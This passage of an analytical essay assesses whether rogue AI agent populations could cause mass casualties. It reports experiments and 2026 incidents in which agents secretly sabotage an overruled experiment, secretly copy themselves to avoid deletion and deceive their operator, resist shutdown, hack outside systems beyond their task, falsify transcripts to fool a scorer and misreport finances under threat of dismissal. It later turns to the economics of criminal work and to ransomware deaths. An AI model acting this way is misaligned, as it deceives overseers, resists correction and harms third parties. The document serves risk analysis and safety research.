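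Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures and found several in which the agent's survival wasn't at stake. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project that it believed would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent to further training. The project's leader had overruled its objections. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly interfered with the experiment and let the team think all was well, and in another eight it interfered openly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes interfered openly. In other simulations, agents that discovered a fraud disobeyed their user's orders by warning the victims.

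These agents acted on something like conscience, a less familiar motive than self-preservation. The stealth argument doesn't rule it out, because an agent may accept a risk to itself for a cause it thinks is right. However, the acts were all small and the agents thought they were protecting someone, so it would take a very strange morality to go from such acts to killing a thousand people.

In one simulation, Gemini did try to avoid deletion. Lynch and colleagues based the simulation on the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a programmer in a blog post. Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but when the operator began winding down Gemini's work, it decided to back itself up first because it couldn't "risk being deleted". It put its memory files online and asked readers to copy them. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible request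 and made a secret copy.

This may be a better guide to a rogue agent's behaviour than the server room scenario. Gemini had a way to preserve itself without physically hurting anyone, and it used it, deceiving its operator.

These percentages all depend on the grader, which is usually another model that classifies each transcript by whether the agent did something harmful. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that one such grader had roughly doubled the number of "murders" counted in tests of this kind. The very large differences between models are probably real, but small ones may come from grading errors.

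### Copying under threat of shutdown

Copying themselves when threatened with shutdown would be one of the main behaviors of agents in a rogue population. In 2025 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves from start to finish. But an agent that copies itself on request has not shown that it wants to survive, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that earlier studies of this kind mainly measured ability, often by telling the model to copy itself.

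Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to measure the inclination instead. They put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster of machines, without mentioning copying. In one setting, the agent had to keep the service responding quickly as demand changed. In the other, an outside process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available.

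Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than it needed in the first setting, but it did in nine of ten trials in the second. Across both settings, the researchers concluded that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying.

The word "uncontrolled" seems too strong. The agent's instructions said that its primary mission was to keep the service continuously available, and starting extra copies is a normal way for an engineer to do that. The agents also had permission to manage the cluster. The second setting therefore can't show whether an agent was trying to survive or pursuing its assigned task too aggressively.

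A variation on the first setting separates the two better. The researchers told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources, which prohibited copying themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini still copied itself in two of ten trials. When the instructions added that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, it copied itself in three of ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies in either case. One extra trial out of ten is very little evidence that the threat of shutdown made o4-mini more likely to break the rules.

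Shutdown experiments have the same problem. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025) that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received conflicting instructions. They reported that the resistance they examined disappeared once they specified in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority.

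This is reassuring about models that have an operator, but nobody would be able to clarify a rogue agent's original instructions. If those instructions told it to finish its task and didn't mention shutdown, it might resist defenders in order to finish, with much the same result as if it wanted to survive.

### Simulated war

Few experiments have given models the chance to kill on a large scale. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, and 4,800 of the simulations tested whether an agent would take a catastrophic step. In two of the four scenarios, the agent led a country at war, either to resist an invasion or to become a dominant power, and the catastrophic step was a nuclear strike. The other two scenarios were set in a biology laboratory.

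The agent chose from a short list of actions over up to 30 rounds. A second model described what happened next, and the researchers set it to report a bad outcome three times out of four. The agent could ask a superior for permission to take the catastrophic step, but the answer was always no.

Most models took the harmful action in some scenarios, at rates between 13% and 99%. Nearly three quarters of these decisions came within the first ten rounds. In the war scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused. The other models were generally more likely to strike when resisting an invasion than when seeking power, perhaps because they treated defence as a justification. When Xu and colleagues questioned the agents afterwards, many denied what they had done or blamed someone else.

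The agents put a task they couldn't complete by gentler means ahead of the deaths it would cause, and they weren't trying to save themselves. This fits the espionage result from Anthropic's study, in which a goal was enough to lead agents to commit espionage even when nothing threatened them. It suggests that an agent with an important enough mission might kill even if it had no interest in survival.

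But the experimental design makes high rates of catastrophic choices easy to get. The list of actions contained exactly one catastrophic option, and the other options kept failing. Choosing from a list in what reads like a war game also takes much less commitment than organising a real attack. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Xu and colleagues found that ordinary models with higher scores on reasoning tests took the catastrophic step less often, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often. In the first setting of the Shanghai tests, however, Qwen3-32b made too many copies 100% of the time without reasoning first and 80% of the time with it. Reasoning helps an agent pursue its goal more effectively, which is safer only if the goal takes enough account of other people's interests.

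### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

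The agents compromised some of Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure while trying to get a passing score on a test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI likewise described their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test.

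Two details matter for rogue populations. First, agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Second, some risked ruining their own chances of passing by running experiments to gather information for the rest. An earlier section suggested that near-identical agents might care about one another as they do about their own copies. Here the agents cooperated without being told to, and their cooperation made them more dangerous to outsiders.

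The agents also tried to hide evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications, which the agents made because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Agents that work hard to deceive a scorer may still think little about the police.

METR's account is the most independent one available, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from it. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

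Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, involving four Claude models and seven separate runs. An outside partner had built the hacking exercises, and the instructions said that the models had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did. Anthropic gives this account of what each model did:

| Model | Harm | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
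| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a real company and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Stopped once it realised they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had been unable to abort its task |

At first Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. It changed its mind about Mythos 5 after rerunning parts of the episode with altered evidence about whether the systems were real. Stronger hints that they were made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

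Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the other main fault recklessness, meaning a readiness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to carry out an independent assessment.

Claude Opus 4 was less likely to blackmail Kyle when it said that it was in a test, but Mythos 5 used the claim that everything was simulated as an excuse to carry on. An agent could harm real people while writing in its notes that they didn't exist, and a threat of retaliation would do little to deter it as long as it maintained this.

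The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case involving Mythos 5, in which testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of its exercise that affected real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on an OpenAI model also took unauthorised actions online during the British tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

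After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour and found nothing else as serious. But only 9.2 million of them showed signs of possible internet access, and in most of those the model probably had no reason to attack anything. In the British tests, when a model had a hacking task, internet access and no safeguards against misuse, it overstepped in about a fifth of runs. A rogue agent would always have internet access and no safeguards.

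### Were these agents rogue?

Headlines called the agents rogue, but critics, including a Techdirt writer, object to the word. The agents were breaking into computers because people had set them that task. They went too far in pursuing it because the tests contained mistakes and the computers weren't properly sealed off. None of them rebelled, and their developers could end the runs.

The critics are right under the definition used here, because these agents worked inside projects that their developers controlled. There is also no sign that the agents wanted to stay in existence. The OpenAI agents that risked their own runs for the group cared more about beating the scorer than about continuing to run.

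These facts are less reassuring about what future agents might do, because an agent can hurt people while pursuing an ordinary task, without rebelling. If its owner disappeared and it needed money for its servers, it would have a task that never ended and nobody to tell it that a target was off limits. The incidents are therefore strongest as evidence for one of the four kinds of motive, in which an agent accepts harm as a side effect, and they provide almost no evidence of agents that want people to die.

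### From a test to a rogue population

Several gaps separate these results from a claim about what rogue populations would do, and they don't all point the same way.

The tests gave agents unusually bad options. The agent in the Kyle scenario could only accept deletion or hurt somebody. A rogue agent that saw a takedown coming could usually move to another machine, as Gemini tried to do by backing itself up, and it would gain far more by moving than by killing one of its pursuers. The high rates of harm in the 2025 tests are therefore a poor estimate of how often such an agent would choose to kill.

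Some models behave better when they suspect a test, which pushes the estimate of rogue agents' willingness to harm up again. A rogue agent that had been paying its own bills for months would have excellent evidence that it was not in a test. If it had behaved well in tests only because it recognised them, it would no longer hold back. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the effect is modest, but it covered only one model in one scenario.

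The step from one victim to thousands is the hardest to defend. Kyle was about to wipe the model, so his death would have been useful to it. A thousand strangers would rarely be in an agent's way, and killing them would create new enemies. Cancelling Kyle's rescue took a single command, while a massacre would normally take a long series of deliberate acts. Xu and colleagues ran simulations that involved mass death, but they supplied both the mission and the weapon. None of the experiments described here gave an agent both a realistic chance to kill thousands of people to survive and a realistic picture of how defenders would respond.

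The real incidents can't fill this gap, because none of them obviously put lives at stake. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether the agents involved would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nobody yet knows whether the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have attacked a hospital if the scorer had been there.

The best results came from recent Claude models with their training intact, but rogue agents would more likely run on open-weight models, possibly with their safety training removed. One open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, did very badly in the server room scenario, at 94%. An altered model could behave worse than any in these studies.

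Deleting rogue agents could also leave survivors that are, on average, more willing to cause harm than the original population. Suppose defenders find 10,000 agents, of which 5% would hurt someone to avoid deletion, and that this works half the time. Defenders delete the 9,500 harmless agents and 250 of the others. The remaining 250 are all willing to cause harm, though a test of the original population would have found only 5% willing. In practice, some harmless agents would also escape, and defenders would search harder for the violent ones, so the effect would be smaller.

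Finally, tests are short compared with the years a rogue agent might operate. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, and most experiments are much briefer. Suppose an agent meets one situation a week in which it could gain by seriously hurting someone, and it causes that harm in one of every thousand such situations. It would then have about a 5% chance of causing serious harm within a year, and a population of 100,000 such agents would cause about 100 cases a week. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, which is far too few to detect a rate of one in a thousand.

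Very few of those cases would be mass killings, since most opportunities to gain by harming someone involve one person or one company. But a large population of agents could harm people regularly even if misconduct were rare, and an agent that had got away with small harms might continue to act harmfully in situations where more lives were at risk.

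## Would agents working for money help clients who plan mass murder?

A rogue agent has to pay for its servers, and the people willing to pay it may want help with terrible things. An agent with no wish to hurt anyone could then have a motive to help kill thousands of people if a client offered it money.

### What rogue agents could sell

Rogue agents could sell what ordinary AI agents sell, such as computer code, translations and blog posts. Qu and colleagues think remote programming would suit rogue agents especially well, because clients can divide it into small tasks and test the results. Agents can also earn money without clients. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission during its training.

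But lawful companies sell AI services too, and they have large advantages. Suppose a company that buys computing in bulk pays $10 for the computing a job needs. It can charge $10.50 and profit from millions of such jobs, and if it charged $15, a rival would undercut it. A rogue agent that rents servers in small amounts under false names might pay $12 for the same computing, so it would lose money at $10.50. According to this argument, competition leaves rogue agents only the work that lawful providers refuse.

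The market for AI models partly supports the argument. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the number of companies renting out models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and that more than 20 offered some of the same open-weight models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, and attributes the faster decline since May 2024 to competition. Du finds no such steady decline for the most advanced models. But a rogue agent would probably run an open-weight model, so it would be selling in the most competitive part of the market.

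But these prices are for raw use of a model, and finished work may leave more room for profit. An agent on stolen machines pays nothing for computing, so it could undercut competitors who pay for it. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow field, or some of the time. Competition therefore probably wouldn't drive rogue agents out of honest work completely, but it would make crime relatively more attractive. Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent released for a harmless purpose might drift into crime after discovering it pays much better.

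Governments could unintentionally add to this pressure. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, someone sets up a freelance marketplace for rogue AIs on the dark web, and many countries later make it a crime to pay the AIs. Such a law would drive away law-abiding customers first.

Even so, very little of the work that lawful providers refuse involves murder. Spammers and fraudsters are far more common than mass killers, and they need help every month.

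### What would a mass killer have to pay?

By the earlier test, G > Δp × V, an agent that values its future at $1 million should want more than $500,000 for a job that adds 50 percentage points to its risk of destruction. It should want even more if the offer might be a trap. If only one such offer in five comes from a real client who will pay, and the rest come from undercover police or swindlers but carry the same risk, the fee would have to exceed $2.5 million.

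Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and very few of them have $2.5 million. Aum Shinrikyo had both the intent and the money, but it also had its own scientists. A client would have little reason to pay so much, since an open-weight model without its safety training is cheap to run. A rogue agent would have to offer something the client couldn't get from that model, such as access to a computer system the agent had already broken into.

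A client who plans mass murder is also unlikely to come back, because most mass killers end up dead or in prison. A fraudster who pays $5,000 a month brings the agent $60,000 a year and attracts much less attention.

An agent with less to lose has more reason to take the job. In the earlier example, the agent that expected to last only ten more weeks could profit from a fee of just over $50,000 if it trusted the client. The agents most likely to accept are therefore those that are running out of money or expect defenders to find them soon.

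Some evidence suggests that models behave worse under this kind of pressure. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers had four models manage a company's finances and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the results correctly in two profitable years, but models began to misreport them when the company lost money. Falsifying accounts is much less serious than helping with a massacre, though, and the experiment doesn't show how much further a model would go.

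### What human suppliers have done

Some human criminals have turned down similar business. Darknet markets are hidden websites where people sell drugs and other illegal goods. In 2018, some of them stopped listing fentanyl, an opioid up to 100 times stronger than heroin. According to IDPC's *Dark web dealers voluntarily ban deadly fentanyl* (2018), Vince O'Brien of Britain's National Crime Agency thought the operators had made a commercial decision, because deaths attract the police. He said the markets that refused fentanyl also refused weapons and explosives.

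The operators gave up some sales to protect the rest of their business, as the argument for stealth predicts, even though fentanyl was linked to a fairly small number of deaths. ITV News' *Dark web drug suppliers 'voluntarily banning' deadly synthetic opioid fentanyl* (2018) reported 75 deaths linked to the drug in England and Wales in 2017. But other markets kept selling it. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, tracked fentanyl and other opioids on 12 large markets throughout 2019. It found signs both that closing markets deterred some sellers and that the trade moved elsewhere.

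People who try to sell nuclear material have often ended up dealing with undercover police. In Moldova, investigators working with the FBI carried out four stings in five years, in which an officer posed as a gangster (The Moscow Times (2015)). Undercover officers also posed as buyers in many of Georgia's cases. The Harvard nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn said in The Moscow Times' report on Georgia that "real buyers are rare." One Georgian case did seem to involve some.

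Sellers therefore struggle to find a buyer they can trust. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2015 that Western intelligence services feared thieves had stolen enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb and had been looking for a buyer for sixteen years. Police stings create some of the apparent demand. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler (2014), in *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region*, note that recorded trafficking incidents fell by about half in 1996 and 1997, after Germany stopped its sting operations. Without stings, the police would also have missed some real smugglers, so the drop doesn't show that half the trade was fake.

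A sting operation can fool a criminal for years. Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese trafficker, spent three years negotiating drug, weapons and nuclear deals with an undercover American agent. He offered plutonium to a supposed Iranian general, and in March 2026 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to the IRS's *Foreign national sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2026).

Georgian officials told reporters that organised crime groups seemed to have decided that nuclear smuggling wasn't worth the risk. Some people who still tried it were desperate. One pair caught with bomb-grade uranium were a bankrupt dairy farmer and a former physicist who said he couldn't afford his daughter's medical care. This fits the prediction that suppliers with little to lose are the most likely to accept.

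### The Khan network

The biggest exception is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, who for many years ran a network that sold nuclear technology. His customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. American officials said Libya alone had paid at least $100 million (Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal*, 2004). To fill the Libyan order, Khan used old contacts in Western Europe and South Africa, some of whom he had worked with in the 1980s (Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*).

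Khan's clients were governments, which could pay enormous sums and place further orders. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, Pakistan's government knew what he was doing but ignored it because its own weapons programme depended on him. His network was also good at finding countries with weak export controls. For years, then, Khan had a great deal to gain and little risk of provoking a response. After he was exposed in 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him. An Independent Institute article on a later study of the network notes that some of his associates seemed to have escaped the police and could go back into business.

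Conscience didn't stop Khan's suppliers, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes most of the central figures as well-off people motivated mainly by greed, who excused themselves by saying it was unfair that only some countries had nuclear weapons. They also took advantage of the civilian uses of much of the equipment. It must have helped that governments often want nuclear weapons as a deterrent, so a supplier could believe that nobody would die. Someone whose client openly plans a massacre doesn't have that excuse.

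A government could offer a rogue agent the same money, repeat business and protection. But most governments that could afford this would have better AI systems of their own, so they would want a rogue agent mainly because they could easily disown it.

### When almost every agent refuses

A client who plans mass murder needs only one agent to help. If 10,000 rogue agents receive an offer and each independently has a 0.01% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to people who might release destructive agents.

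Nobody knows the real acceptance rate, and the chance that at least one agent accepts depends heavily on it. That chance is about 10% if the rate is 0.001% per agent, and nearly 100% if the rate is 0.1%.

Copies of one model don't decide independently, either. In the extreme case, all 10,000 would give the same answer, and the chance that any accepted would be only 0.01%. But a request that persuaded one copy would then persuade them all, so a client who kept rephrasing it might end up with 10,000 willing suppliers. The true figure could therefore be far above or below 63%.

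Agents built on different models would vary more. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on economic tasks and found that they broke business rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. These rates are weak evidence about murder, but they suggest that a mixed population would include some much less scrupulous agents. Experience can also make an agent less likely to refuse, as it did in the earlier coding experiment. Agents built to destroy might help without being paid.

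The client still has to find the willing agent, which may be harder than the 63% suggests, because agents that refuse might report the client to prevent a crackdown. Suppose the client approaches agents one at a time, and each has a 0.01% chance of accepting and a 1% chance of reporting the client. After about 70 approaches, the client has probably been reported, but an even chance of an acceptance would take nearly 7,000. The client has only about a 1% chance of finding a supplier before being reported.

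An anonymous marketplace would make it easier for the client to find a willing agent, because the client could post one advertisement and wait for replies. But police posing as agents could also reply.

An agent that accepts the job may not be able to do it. If one accepted job in a hundred led to mass casualties, the 63% chance of acceptance would mean about a 0.6% chance of mass casualties per offer. That risk would add up if many clients made offers.

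### Taking the money and doing nothing

An agent that cares only about money does better by taking the fee and disappearing than by helping the client, because it earns just as much and provokes a much weaker response.

People have already taken money for murders they never carried out. Besa Mafia was a dark-web scam that claimed to offer hitmen, typically for $5,000 to $20,000 in bitcoin. Vice reported that the site, under various names, received thousands of orders. One customer sent it about $5,000 to have her ex-husband killed, got no refund and was sentenced to five years in prison (*Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, 2023). Another lost $20,000, and federal agents arrested him after hackers gave the authorities information about the site's users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Cheating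 such clients is risky too, since Romanian police eventually arrested five men suspected of running the site.

Fraud can also drive out real suppliers. Suppose a client would pay $1 million for guaranteed help with an attack, but knows that nine out of ten sellers are frauds. The client should pay no more than $100,000, far below the $500,000 that the agent in the earlier example would need to make the job worthwhile. Agents that would really have helped therefore drop out, and only the frauds remain. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the bad used cars that drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart.

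Clients could try to protect themselves by paying only on delivery. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can release a payment once a seller has delivered, so that strangers can trade without trusting each other. But a program can check that a file has arrived much more easily than it can check that the advice in it is good, so a dishonest agent could still be paid for worthless advice.

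A language-model agent might also be more honest with its clients than a greedy person would be. Developers train models to complete users' tasks, and an agent that still did this but no longer refused harmful requests might work diligently for a client planning mass murder. However, METR found that agents often cheat when a task is too hard, so the client might still receive convincing but useless work.

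Cheating the client doesn't always save the victim. A Minnesota man who had tried to hire a killer through Besa Mafia grew impatient and shot his wife himself, according to Oxygen. A would-be mass killer defrauded by an agent would have less money, but might keep looking for another way.

### Helping without knowing it

An agent could also contribute to a massacre unknowingly if a client divided the plan into jobs that each looked harmless. Its only motive would be to finish an ordinary job. Neither fear of defenders nor a conscience would stop it, because it wouldn't see anything wrong.

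People sometimes claim to have been in this position. The two men caught selling bomb-grade uranium in Georgia said they had believed it was for scientific work, though the former physicist admitted he should have known better. It is often hard to tell whether such a supplier was deceived or preferred not to ask.

A client whose jobs look harmless may not need rogue agents, since lawful services would accept the same work, probably at a lower price. But a lawful company can keep records, notice a suspicious pattern in a customer's requests, close the account and respond to a court order. A rogue agent would appeal to such a client mainly because it might do none of these things. Agents can also pass work on to people. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. Those people may know even less about the purpose of a job than the agent does.

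An agent could protect itself by asking clients what the work was for and refusing anything suspicious. But if it turned away one job in twenty, it would earn about 5% less than a competitor that asked no questions, and could afford fewer copies. Defenders could offset the competitor's advantage by removing agents that had contributed to an attack, whether or not they knew about it. But if only one job in ten million contributed to a massacre, almost no lineage of copies would ever lose anything by not asking.

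## How many people could attacks for profit kill as a side effect?

A rogue agent that commits crimes for money can kill people without wanting to. If it locks a hospital's computers, doctors can lose access to records, scans and test results, and ambulances may have to drive to another hospital. Disabling a power or water company can endanger people who depend on the supply at home. The agent may never find out about any deaths, because it may learn only whether the hospital or company paid.

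Deaths raise an agent's risk of destruction only if somebody notices them and connects them to the attack. People die in hospitals every day, so the connection is hard to make, and this weakens the argument for stealth.

### Düsseldorf and London

In September 2020 ransomware disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital, and the hospital stopped admitting new patients. An ambulance took a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to a hospital 32 kilometres away, and she died shortly after arriving. CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)* says the attackers probably hit the hospital by mistake, because they addressed their ransom note to the affiliated university. When the police told them they had hit a hospital, they dropped the demand, handed over the decryption key and disappeared. Even with the key, restoring the systems took nearly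 two weeks.

Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide. After an autopsy and a minute-by-minute reconstruction, prosecutor Markus Hartmann concluded that the woman was so ill that she would have died whichever hospital admitted her. *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (Schneier, 2020) quotes his view that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome". Hartmann still expected ransomware to kill somebody eventually, because a slightly less sick patient might have survived with prompt treatment.

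The attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, contributed to a death. A Russian gang called Qilin locked the company's computers on 3 June 2024 and demanded $50 million. The attack delayed over 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), and services took until December to recover fully. A year after the attack, one of the affected hospital groups announced that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's unexpected death. Doctors had also recorded two cases of major harm, 11 of moderate harm and 120 of minor harm, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025).

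Qilin refused to accept responsibility and suggested that the attack was retaliation for British involvement in unspecified wars. It doesn't seem to have been deterred. It claimed 66 attacks on hospitals, clinics and other care providers in 2025, more than any other gang, according to Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup healthcare* (2026). DarkSide, by contrast, closed within a week of causing a highly visible fuel shortage.

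### The deaths that only statistics reveal

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many people such attacks kill. It matches a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that weren't under attack. If the gap in death rates was larger at the attacked hospitals, the attack was the likely reason.

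Using similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state for comparison, Neprash and colleagues found that the gap was 1.27 percentage points larger (standard error 0.44). Using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, they found it was 1.40 points larger (standard error 0.45). The average death rate was about 3.7%, so the attacks raised it by more than a third. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduced the estimates only slightly but made them less certain.

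Diverted ambulances and delayed care likely caused the rise in deaths. In an earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that hospitals treated 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance and earned 44% less from outpatient scans in the first week of an attack. They also found that deaths rose more in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to either problem.

But the manuscript found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients who died during attacks might have died within weeks anyway. The much larger number of ordinary deaths could also hide a real rise.

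Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and the study found no clear increase in deaths among patients already there. A study of a 2021 attack in San Diego suggests that new emergency patients may fare worse. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed*, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function at nearby hospitals fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% figure may rest on very few patients, since one such survivor among 22 would produce it.

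### How many attacks would kill a thousand people?

According to the email security company Paubox, an earlier version of the study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That version's estimated increases in the death rate, 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points, would produce those totals if about 5,500 of the patients studied were in the attacked hospitals. The published version's larger estimates would mean 70 to 77 deaths among the same number of patients, or about 22 to 126 after allowing for the margins of error.

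The manuscript covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, so the middle estimate is roughly one Medicare death per attack. The data leave out younger patients and older people with private Medicare plans. If including them doubled the number of deaths, the estimate would be roughly two deaths per attack.

Hospitals worldwide may now suffer about 90 ransomware attacks a year. Comparitech counted 445 attacks on care providers in 2025, but many of the targets were probably clinics or dental practices. In the 2016 to 2021 database, 74 of the 374 attacks involved hospitals, and the same share of 445 is about 90.

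| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare deaths per hospital attack | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| All deaths per hospital attack | 0.6 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Hospital attacks needed for 1,000 deaths | 1,700 | 500 | 300 |
| Deaths a year from 90 attacks | 50 | 180 | 300 |

By the middle estimate, ransomware gangs already kill about 180 hospital patients a year, and hospital attacks would have to become five or six times as common to kill a thousand a year.

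The number of attacks is uncertain. Comparitech could confirm only 155 of the 445 attacks it counted, and gangs sometimes lie about their victims. But the FBI counted 460 in 2025 on American health care alone, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026), though that figure may include attacks on companies that don't treat patients.

The estimate also leaves out people who needed a hospital after the attack began. The manuscript reports a smaller rise in the death rate, of about half a percentage point, among patients admitted during the first week, but hospitals may have been admitting different kinds of patients by then. Small rural hospitals are under-represented in the data, and an attack on one might be deadlier because the next hospital is further away. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Neprash began a study of rural and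 safety-net hospitals in July 2026.

### A thousand deaths that nobody notices

Deaths from 500 attacks by unrelated gangs wouldn't count as mass casualties under the definition used here, because the attacks wouldn't be part of a single act or campaign. But if a single lineage carried out all 500 with shared tools and accounts, they would be one campaign. A rogue population could therefore cause mass casualties even if no agent in it caused more than a few deaths.

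In the Rogue Replication Timeline, 70,000 agents are trying to make money. If only one in 140 of them attacked one hospital a year, there would be 500 attacks a year. But hospitals would probably improve their defences, and the easiest targets would run out, so deaths might not keep rising in proportion to the number of agents.

Nobody at a single hospital would be likely to notice the increase in deaths. When the average attack in the study began, about 75 Medicare patients were in the hospital. At the average death rate, about three of them would have died anyway, and the attack would add one more death. Doctors might have no way of telling which death the attack caused. Hartmann's team spent two months investigating one patient's death and found that the attack hadn't killed her.

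An agent would therefore have little reason to fear punishment for these deaths, even if it knew it was causing them. Defenders might still pursue it for the ransom demands or the disruption.

### When many systems fail together

A single attack could kill many more people if it disabled hundreds of hospitals at once. The middle estimate implies about 0.9 deaths per affected hospital, so an attack would have to affect about 1,100 hospitals to kill a thousand people. That is roughly a quarter of the 4,531 American general hospitals counted in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*.

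The real number might be lower, but deaths could also rise faster than the number of hospitals affected. When one hospital shuts its emergency department, its neighbours can usually take the patients. They couldn't if they had lost their computers too.

Attacks increasingly reach several places at once. In 2021, 70% of ransomware attacks on American health care affected more than one facility, up from 18% in 2016, according to Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*. An accident caused a much larger failure in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*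 (2026).

NotPetya, the malware that hit Ukraine in 2017, also spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Whoever released it may not have cared where it went, but it is hard to see what they gained from disrupting American hospitals.

These cases show that one fault or one piece of malware can reach enough computers, but neither case is known to have caused close to a thousand deaths. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within hours and many computers were working again the same day, whereas an attacker who wanted a ransom would try to keep them locked.

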